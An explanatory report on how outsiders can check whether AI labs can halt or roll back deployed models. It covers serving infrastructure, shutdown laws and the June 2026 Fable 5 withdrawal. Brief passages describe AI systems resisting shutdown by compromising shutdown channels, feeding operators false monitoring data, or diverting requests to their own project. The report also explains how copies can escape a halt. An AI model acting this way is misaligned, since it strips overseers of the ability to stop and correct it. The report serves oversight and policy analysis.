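# How outsiders can verify that an AI lab can halt a deployed model

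## What halting a deployed model involves, and what an outsider would have to check

A deployed AI model is one that people and programs outside the team that built it can use, usually over the internet through a chatbot, an app, or another company's software. Companies that build the most capable models say they can switch off a deployed model that turns out to be dangerous, or replace it with an earlier version. Legislators have begun trying to require this ability by law, for instance through the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026. Companies do sometimes withdraw models, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it took Claude Fable 5 away from every user. But when a company promises that it could do this again, quickly and completely and perhaps in worse conditions, most of the people who would rely on that promise cannot see inside the company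 to check it.

Experts differ on how hard it is to halt a model, and much of the difference depends on where the model runs. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in Scientific American, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He thinks a local cutoff switch is probably trivial to build if the defenders know where the system is running, because someone can unplug a cable. He thinks halting a system on a global scale would be almost impossible.

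In this report, a *halt* stops a deployed model from answering requests or acting, everywhere the lab says the model has stopped. A *rollback* replaces a deployed model or its configuration with an earlier version while the service keeps running.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone types a question into a phone app. The app sends the text and a key that identifies the account to the developer's API (application programming interface), the address where the developer's computers accept requests from other software. A gateway receives the request. *AIBrix* (2025) describes an open-source serving system in which all traffic enters through the gateway, which also limits how much each customer may send per minute.

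Next, a router picks a *replica*, one of many running copies of the same model. PyTorch's *SMG*, an account of a gateway that Google Cloud, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud use in production, gives the order as clients, gateway, router, workers, and lists eight rules the router can use to choose a worker. The worker holds the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, in the memory of specialised chips. It performs *inference*, which means running the trained model to produce an answer, a fragment of a word at a time. The answer then returns by the same route.

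The *control plane* runs alongside this path. It consists of the software and credentials that staff use to start, stop and reroute the servers. In AIBrix, it registers models, adjusts the number of replicas to match demand and enforces policies. A lab would normally halt a model through its control plane, so anyone who holds those credentials can in practice halt the model. These systems are open source, so anyone can read how they work. A closed lab's own system presumably has the same parts under other names.

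An operator can break the path at any of these points, but the results differ. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) describes a controller that can "hide" a replica. A tag stops the gateway from sending the replica new requests, but the replica stays awake. A customer can't distinguish a hidden replica from a dismantled one, since neither answers. However, an operator can return the hidden one to service just by removing the tag, and anyone with a route around the gateway might still be able to query it.

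*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides the ways of stopping an AI system into *intervention levels*, from the chips and buildings up to the software and communication links through which the system acts. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown order and may not be the developer. Each level also has *intervention actions*, some narrow and some broad. On the network, for example, an owner can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and in the infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

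*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges similar interventions as a ladder and gives a reason why each rung might fail. The table below combines that ladder with CSET's levels and owners and the path of the request.

| Where the stop happens | What it does | Who controls it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or key, at the gateway | Refuses one customer's requests | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | The model, for everyone else |
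| Router | Sends no new requests to any replica | Whoever runs the serving system | Replicas that stay loaded; routes that bypass the router |
| Replicas | Ends the programs and clears the weights from memory | Whoever runs the servers | Copies on servers that other firms run |
| Data centre | Cuts power or network to some chips or to the building | The data-centre operator | Copies at other sites |
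| Internet links | Cuts the site's connections | Transit providers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Traffic over any link the order missed |
| Electricity grid | Disconnects the site | The utility, the grid operator, the government | The same site, on backup power; copies abroad |

From about the third or fourth row down, the developer no longer controls the measure. Measures lower in the table also disrupt more unrelated services, because a data centre hosts many services besides the one at fault. Cutting grid power is the bluntest measure, but not the most reliable. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

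### Halts, rollbacks and lesser measures

Many of a developer's options for dealing with a misbehaving model stop short of halting it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the options into five kinds.

- *User-based restrictions* block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
- *Access frequency limits* cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users or of applications.
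- *Capability or feature restrictions* take something away from the model. The developer might shorten the stretch of text it can consider at once, filter its outputs, stop customers from training it further, or limit its freedom to set itself new sub-goals.
- *Use case restrictions* forbid high-stakes applications, for example, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser.
- *Shutdown* has grades of its own: pulling the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying the model and the systems around it, and barring its return until an independent review approves.

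Of the five measures, only shutdown halts a model. Under a frequency limit (a throttle) or a feature restriction, the model keeps answering, either more slowly or with fewer features. Rollback is not listed separately among the five. O'Brien and colleagues treat it mainly as a fallback for customers who depend on the service, alongside ordinary software and human operators. A proper rollback still includes a halt, because the newer version has to stop running everywhere, but the older version may be no safer. Their framework lets a developer withdraw earlier versions too if it is unclear that going back would fix the fault.

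A careless report of a shutdown could mislead if users on the approved list still have access. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an instance of a model starts diverting other users' requests to a project of its own. An automatic limit then closes the API to everyone except a small set of essential users. The model is still running, and about 15% of the answers those users receive are unrelated to their questions. The security team has to order a full shutdown to stop it. A company could have described the automatic limit as a shutdown, and nearly all its customers would have agreed because they had lost access.

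### The parts of the claim

"We can halt it" is really six claims, and a lab could be right about some of them and wrong about others.

The lab is claiming, first, that somebody has the *authority to decide* and will use it. In the same scenario, the team finishes its analysis at five in the morning, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the team leader orders the shutdown alone because the playbook permits it. An outsider can ask to see such a playbook and check whether it names deputies. Willingness is harder to check from a document. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial, since shutting down disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies stop dangerous machinery, gives an example from outside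 AI. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them was allowed to press, and he died ten days later.

*Technical means* are the controls themselves. A demonstration can show that they work on the day, but conditions may be harder in an emergency. Colgan and colleagues consider an AI system that compromises the computers a shutdown order would have to pass through, or feeds its operators false monitoring data so that they see no reason to give the order.

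*Time to halt* is the time from the decision to stop a model until the last copy covered by the lab's claim has stopped. It excludes the time spent noticing the problem and arguing about it, which takes most of the night in the scenario above. A lab with a short time to halt may therefore still be slow to stop harm to victims. How much speed matters depends on the failure. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

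*Completeness* means that every copy within the claim has stopped. It needs a discussion of its own, below.

A halted model has to *stay stopped*, but engineers build serving systems to keep services running. The gateway in PyTorch's account retries failed requests automatically. AIBrix runs on Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing software across many machines. Kubernetes replaces programs that disappear until their number matches a set target. If an operator shuts down the replicas without lowering that target, Kubernetes may restore them within minutes. A single check right after the halt would miss this, so an outsider has to keep checking, and has to ask who could lift the halt and with whose approval.

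The last part is *safe restoration*. O'Brien and colleagues want a model tested before it returns, ideally with outside auditors and red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults), and an extremely high bar for restoring any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They also warn that service contracts that guarantee minimum uptime could put pressure on a company to bring a dangerous model back early. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

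### Why completeness is the hardest part

A lab can use a document to show that it has the authority to halt a model, and a demonstration to show that it has the technical means. The halt is complete only if there is no *residual copy*, meaning a copy of the halted model that is still answering requests or acting. Finding one would disprove a lab's claim that the halt was complete, but even an extensive search that finds none could have missed a place where a copy is running.

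A halt can miss copies of the model on the lab's own servers. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026), a paper on distributed serving software, points out that two replicas can be in different rollout or failure states. During an update, one may therefore run the new version while another runs the old. A replica that has lost contact with the control plane may also miss the order to stop. Copies may also run outside the lab's servers. O'Brien and colleagues list partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, any of whom may host the model or only reach it through the API. They advise labs to record who has access and by what means, whether anyone else holds the full model, and where each copy runs. Without this inventory, a lab cannot know that it has halted every copy, and an outsider has nothing to check the halt against.

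Sites that run a copy of a model are harder to find than sites that train one. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues note, so many more sites could do it, and they tend to be smaller.

A lab can also make a complete halt easier to achieve by claiming to have stopped the model in fewer places. If it claims only to have stopped the model on its own API, it can be telling the truth while a cloud partner still serves the same weights. An outsider therefore has to establish which deployments the claim covers before testing it, and then ask whether they include the copies that could do harm.

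### Who is looking, and what they can see

Outsiders are in very different positions. An ordinary user can see whether an app answers, but an answer proves little about which model produced it. The gateway in PyTorch's account can give an app access to many models at once, including those of outside vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the app may switch models without its users noticing.

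A business customer sees more, because it calls the API directly, asks for a model by name, and can log every response and error with the time it arrived. It cannot see behind the gateway, so it cannot tell whether a replica has been deleted or only hidden. Some business customers, however, license the weights and run the model on hardware they lease, so they know things the developer does not. Colgan and colleagues base their main scenario on such a deployment, in which the licence gives the developer no operational control over the customer's system.

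An auditor works inside the lab by agreement, and can in principle read logs, question staff and watch a shutdown. The agreement limits what the auditor can examine, and under any agreement the auditor mostly examines records the lab produced.

If the law allows it, a regulator can check a lab's account against records from a cloud company. O'Brien and colleagues think cloud companies could report how much computing each customer uses with no extra effort, because they already bill by chip-hour. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes further and proposes controls inside data centres, including systems that classify the work chips are doing. Cloud companies' records would still need interpreting, because heavy chip use does not identify the model running on the chips.

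A foreign government generally has no power to demand any of this. It can query the service from its own territory and inspect data centres there, but otherwise it relies on its intelligence services and on what the lab or the lab's home government tells it. In *Beyond Training*, a study of twenty mechanisms for governing models while they run, Ansari (2026) sees some promise in agreements between states, which could set up certification bodies that no country could build alone. But Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and finds that even those already in commercial use work only where the party running the model cooperates. That party may not be the one that trained the model, so an outsider may need to question a company other than the developer.

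### How much a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an outsider does get to watch a lab halt its model, many times over, and every attempt succeeds. Let *p* be the unknown chance that any one attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate would make such a run of luck improbable, so the usual method is to find the value of *p* at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

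(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a halt succeeds in all *n* tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, as long as *n* is more than a handful. Any higher failure rate would produce an unbroken run of successes less than one time in twenty. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Showing with 95% confidence that a halt fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 tests without a failure, which is more than five years of weekly testing.

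The formula also makes the lab's halt look more reliable than it may be, because real tests are rarely independent. They share the same staff, credentials and server inventory. If the inventory omits a cloud partner's copy, the halt will miss that copy in all 299 tests, which together provide about as much information on that point as one test. Tests also tend to happen on quiet, scheduled days with the right people at their desks, but the failure rate that matters is the one during an emergency. And a result from two years ago applies to servers and software that the lab may since have replaced.

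Counting successes is also difficult because testers can record only the failures they notice. If a copy of the model keeps running and nobody finds it, they will count the test as a success.

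## What labs promise and what laws require

Outsiders who can't watch a lab halt a model can still read the safety frameworks that labs publish and the bills and laws that legislatures publish. These documents are the weakest evidence that a halt would work, because a company can write down a procedure it has never tried. But a published promise records what the lab claims it can stop, so customers, regulators and courts can hold the lab to it. A law can determine who may demand proof, and whether they may demand it before an emergency or only afterwards.

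### Frameworks written for models not yet released

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it will look for in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Perez examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none contains a commitment to halt a model already in use.

Each framework does contain a promise to hold back, but it applies before a model is deployed. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes three scenarios for what competitors might be doing, and in two of them the company commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the company judge before release whether a risk is unacceptable and, if it is, withhold deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the company "halt further development" of a model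 that reaches its "Critical" danger threshold until it has specified safeguards for that level of danger.

Even a commitment to "halt" may require less than it seems to. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to Perez, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

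Perez did not survey Meta's or xAI's own frameworks. Both companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which likewise deal with delaying or withholding a model. In September 2026, executives from Meta, xAI, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends layers of controls and audits but does not address halting an AI system.

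Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 is older and more general than the other company documents, but it comes closest to a checkable promise. It asks product teams to describe their rollback plan and their support for turning features off, including how long each takes to reach every endpoint. An outsider who obtained such a description would have specific times to test. But as Perez points out, the standard assumes the product can be stopped and never requires anyone to build a way to stop it.

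Labs may be able to halt their models despite these gaps. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user in June, yet its July policy still doesn't promise that it would withdraw a model. The omission leaves outsiders without a stated scope, target time or trigger. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* identifies the missing trigger as an industry-wide problem, since published frameworks contain no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

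Company documents may also become less trustworthy as models improve. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments while also being good at deception and obscuring evidence. The policy therefore holds such analyses to very high evidentiary standards. Perez considers this a poor safeguard against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

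### Seven binding duties among forty instruments

Perez's survey covers forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services: laws, international agreements, technical standards and the company frameworks above. It leaves out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only forbid a particular output.

For each instrument, Perez recorded whether it contains any of three binding mechanisms: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the ability to halt. Perez also recorded whether the halt would apply to a running system, a service, a product's presence on the market, or the decision to develop or release a model. Perez did not count suspending a single user as a halt.

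Seven of the forty contain a binding mechanism. Thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Perez's table counts those thirteen as one entry, which makes the proportion seven out of twenty-eight.

| Instrument | Stop it provides for | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers can interrupt a high-risk system; its deployer must suspend use; authorities can order withdrawal or recall | A risk that the deployer, provider or authority identifies, or a breach of the Act |
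| California AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes a customer's licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | The provider stops generating and transmitting the content; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances |
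| China, Measures on human-like interactive AI (2026) | The provider limits functions or stops the service; regulators can order it stopped | A major security threat; refusal to correct a fault |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | A minister can order a company to cease or correct a violation | An investigation that finds a breach of safety duties |
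| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; state agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |

Only three of the seven laws cover a system already in operation: the EU's, Vietnam's and the older of the two Korean acts. The Korean power looks the strongest, because a company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But under the same act, the minister can only recommend that companies adopt an emergency shutdown function. An agency could therefore request a shutdown from a company that never built a way to perform one, and the company could presumably cite that as good cause.

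Of the forty instruments, none in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that a deployed model depends on. Most of the forty let the regulated company judge whether the conditions for a stop have been met, or provide for a stop only after somebody has detected a breach. Perez counts only two risk triggers that don't depend on the company's judgement, one in Korea and one in a transitional clause of the Vietnamese law.

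For someone trying to verify a halt, the most serious omission is a way to check the company's evidence. Perez finds that under almost every instrument, regulators act on information supplied by the company they regulate. Regulators of aircraft, railways and chemical plants also rely on company data, but they have institutions for questioning it, and AI regulators so far have none. Reporting laws only partly help. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but neither authorizes the agency that receives the report to interrupt the model.

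### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring. It requires that human overseers be able to interrupt these systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define "safe state". The provider must build the stop mechanism, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, appoints the people who may trigger it.

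Before the system goes on sale, the provider must assess in its technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs, and explain them to the deployer in the instructions. A national authority can restrict or recall a system whose documentation is missing, but no public authority has any power over the stop button.

Under the Act, a deployer that suspects a risk must suspend its use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. A provider that takes corrective action must tell its distributors and deployers. Reports of serious incidents are due within two to fifteen days, depending on the case. Perez observes that none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

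A different provision, Article 93, lets the European Commission require providers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies to the European market, so a company could presumably comply by withdrawing the model from sale in Europe while running the same weights elsewhere. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also promise to withdraw or recall a model if they find its risks unacceptable. The risks they must assess include losing the ability to shut down a model, but each signatory decides for itself what is acceptable.

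### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require the government to check that a halt took place, which the European law does not. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the bill, and Roll Call covered its launch in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The official House record dates its introduction to 23 July 2026 and lists no later version. Perez traces the bill as far as a subcommittee on cybersecurity. The clauses that follow come from a draft published by Lieu's office and dated ten days before introduction.

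The bill covers a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others through an API or a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have required more than $100 million of computing, at cloud prices, to develop. A smaller firm that hosts a copy of the same model would not be covered unless the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must update the definitions every year, chose to include it.

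Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to require these companies to be able to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The draft does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference, and it sets no maximum time for any of the four actions. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring several graduated measures, including throttling, feature restrictions, and rollback to an earlier version, but could leave them out. Voluntary standards for shutdowns would be due from the Secretary three months after the binding rule.

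A halt can be ordered only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The others are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The Secretary determines whether an incident has occurred after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If one has, the company can be ordered to take proportionate action. It must then, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data a system automatically records about its own operation), notify users and operators, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

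Once the company sends its confirmation, the Secretary must verify compliance "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Because the list uses "or", a team of inspectors with access to the servers would satisfy the clause, but so, apparently, would an official reading telemetry that the company had supplied. Verification is also harder because the company must preserve the weights. It can't prove compliance by destroying the model, so the government has to establish that the preserved model is not running anywhere.

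All of this checking comes after an order. The Secretary could subpoena documents or open an investigation at any time, and might use those powers to ask a company for early proof that its controls work. But the draft does not require the Secretary to ask for proof or the company to rehearse a shutdown. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count as covered incidents, so the company would not have to report a test in which a model defeated its shutdown mechanism. Outsiders might first learn whether the mechanism works during an emergency.

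The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the part that governs orders. However, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception could cover a software fault that made a shutdown fail in a real emergency, as long as the company fixed the fault within those 30 days.

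Outsiders other than the federal government would learn little from the process. Under the draft, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions ordered, but need not report whether the halt was complete.

Two other federal efforts are at least as far from becoming law. In September the Senate blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to speed up a separate kill-switch bill (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). In November three House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that this phrase describes a judgement and gives officials nothing to measure.

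### California, before and after the veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty, two years before Lieu's bill. It would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model, according to the summary on LegiPlex, a database of legislation. Perez writes that a full shutdown would have stopped the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. It would not have covered copies that the developer did not control. In some circumstances, the bill extended the duty to operators of computing clusters, whom the AI Kill Switch Act does not address. Developers would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance and take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

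On 18 September 2026, Newsom's office announced an executive order to speed up outside oversight and "advance creation of an AI 'kill switch'", according to the release reproduced in *Calif. Gov. Newsom issues an executive order to accelerate third-party oversight* (Simmons, 2026). The order convened experts to consider, among other things, how companies and the state could make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous model, but it did not itself create a kill switch.

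Their recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article carried by Lost Coast Outpost, adds that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, and that developers of large systems would have to *demonstrate* that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

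A requirement to demonstrate the ability would close the main gap in the federal bill, because the proof would come before an emergency. How much it proved would depend on what the legislature meant by "demonstrate" and "verified". A company might have to stop a deployed model while an inspector watched, stage the shutdown on a test system, or only submit a written description of its procedure, which wouldn't show that the procedure worked. The official summary doesn't specify which.

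The experts also want independent auditors to test models and labs to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of these proposals is binding yet. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Should a government hold the switch?

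Critics of these proposals worry about how a government would use such a power. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

Lieu's bill addresses the first part of that objection by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its criteria for when a shutdown is justified vary in precision. The thresholds of ten deaths or $100 million in damage are definite, but both apply only after the harm has happened. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is much looser, covering any system that, outside testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Ordinary software agents misinterpret their instructions often enough that a zealous official could find such a scenario most weeks,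 and the main restraint would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

A second objection is that a government might use the power wrongly or on weak evidence. The events of June 2026 lend this objection some support. An export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its models, but the government never published the order and did not state its legal basis. Anthropic disputed the grounds, arguing that the safeguard bypass behind the order was narrow and already known. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

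Supporters of a statute can find their best reply in the same episode. The US government has already gotten a deployed model withdrawn without a dedicated law, so rejecting every bill would leave the government with improvised powers and companies with few procedural protections. Under Lieu's bill, a company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, expect a decision within five days and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, though the order would stay in force in the meantime. Perez would also require each emergency order to state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short period unless officials renew it, and specify what would allow the system to return. The bill includes neither an expiry date nor conditions for restarting.

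A shutdown channel for officials also raises a security objection, because an impostor might try to use it. Perez proposes authenticating every command, checking that the sender has authority for that particular action, and keeping the mechanism out of reach of the system it is meant to stop. Those checks could fail and block a genuine order, which is a reason to test them along with the halt.

Most of these objections concern the power to order a shutdown. They are much weaker against a duty to prove that a shutdown is possible, because a company can demonstrate a halt to an inspector who has no authority to order one. A legislature that did not trust the government with that power could still require the demonstration.

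## What real shutdowns and rollbacks have shown

No law yet requires a lab to demonstrate that it can halt a deployed model, so outsiders have to learn what they can from halts carried out for other reasons. The best documented one took place on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all its customers, three days after releasing them. The two products share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In a PBS interview by Sy and Hudgins, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal said this was the first time, as far as anyone knew, that the government had told a leading AI company to shut off its models because they weren't safe for the public.

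### The demand and the order

The dispute began the evening before, when Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud business. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an Anthropic source says the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern Time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

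The two sides still disagree about how much warning the company had. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic who said nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, posted the next day that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). An official quoted by Politico called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

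The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* gives a more detailed chronology that makes the two versions easier to reconcile. A person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. He then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, asked for more time and information, and did not commit to pulling the model. Officials also said they had been told he was away at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". The written order came more than five hours after noon, which left time for both a 90-minute ultimatum and hours of argument.

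The two sides disagree about the warning, but both say that Anthropic did not withdraw the model when the government first asked. The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 pm, and Fable 5 was still answering customers more than seven hours later. Anthropic could have halted it at any point that afternoon but judged that it shouldn't. Its argument was serious. In later tests, every model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration that had alarmed officials. But an outsider who relies on a lab's ability to halt a model also relies on the lab to agree that there is a reason to halt it.

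The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it came just after 5 pm, and Axios at about 5:30. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

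### When the models stopped answering

Anthropic wrote in its statement that it was "removing access" for all users, but did not say when it would finish. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, noted at 9:01 pm that he could still use Fable 5 in both Anthropic's chatbot and its coding tool. He also ran a script that sent the word "hi" to the model through Anthropic's API about once a minute and logged the replies. The 36th attempt succeeded at 9:57:59 pm. The 37th failed at 9:59 pm with a 404 ("not found") error and a message recommending Claude Opus 4.8 instead. For his account, the halt took effect about four hours and 37 minutes after the order arrived.

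Anthropic's public status page appears to have reported the suspension before it was complete. IsDown, a website that copies companies' status notices, preserved the notice in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), with a time stamp of 12:50 am on 13 June. If that is Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is probable because IsDown dates the start of the incident to 12 June, Anthropic posted the notice at 8:50 pm Eastern on 12 June. Willison's script got answers for more than an hour after that. Anthropic may have announced the suspension before finishing it. IsDown's copy dates from about ten hours after the notice, so Anthropic may instead have posted a more cautious heading and changed it later. In either case, someone who used the status page to time the halt would have placed it more than an hour too early.

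Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, posted its own notice, probably at 9:26 pm Eastern. According to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions. The wording shows that Anthropic needed Amazon's cooperation to cut off access through its cloud service, but not when Amazon finished or whether it cut off every region at once.

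Companies that build Anthropic's models into their products provided further evidence. GitHub (2026) added a note dated 12 June to its launch announcement, telling customers that it had suspended Fable 5 everywhere in Copilot, its coding assistant, and that other Claude models were unaffected. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), a public incident ticket, records that customers who selected Fable 5 got errors until engineers removed the model from the company's services. These errors are more informative than the removal because, while GitLab was still passing requests along, each one was a small test of the halt upstream. After the removal, GitLab's customers could not tell whether the model would have answered.

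Readers of status pages could also have misjudged when the halt ended. Netlify, a web-hosting company, reported at 4:25 am Eastern on 13 June that Fable 5 requests were failing, and marked the incident "resolved" two days later, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Fable 5 did not return for another two weeks, so Netlify presumably meant that it had nothing left to fix. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* was a better source for whether the model stayed off. It used automatic requests, sent every five minutes to both Anthropic's API and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. However, the page displayed only the latest result, so a visitor could not check whether the model had answered earlier.

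### What the withdrawal proved

The episode showed that a lab can withdraw its best frontier model from customers in an evening without disrupting the rest of its service, which was open to reasonable doubt before June. By Anthropic's count, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The withdrawal covered the company's own products and those of firms that resold access, while the older Claude models kept running.

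The government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. So that same evening it cut off everyone, including American customers it could otherwise have kept serving. A test of a total halt, which Anthropic would have passed, would not have revealed this problem. Anyone who wants to know whether a lab can halt a model for one group, such as users in a particular country or customers in a particular industry, therefore has to ask about that separately.

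There is much less evidence that the shutdown was complete. Anthropic's claim covered customers and users, and the order allowed its American employees to keep using both models. Some copies probably kept running inside the company. In the weeks that followed, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and measured how often it stopped the technique Amazon had found. Government researchers also tested the new safeguards. Much of that work would have been difficult without a running copy of the model. This wasn't improper, since the company never claimed to have stopped internal use. But members of the public who read that Fable 5 was "offline" could easily have believed that no copy was running anywhere.

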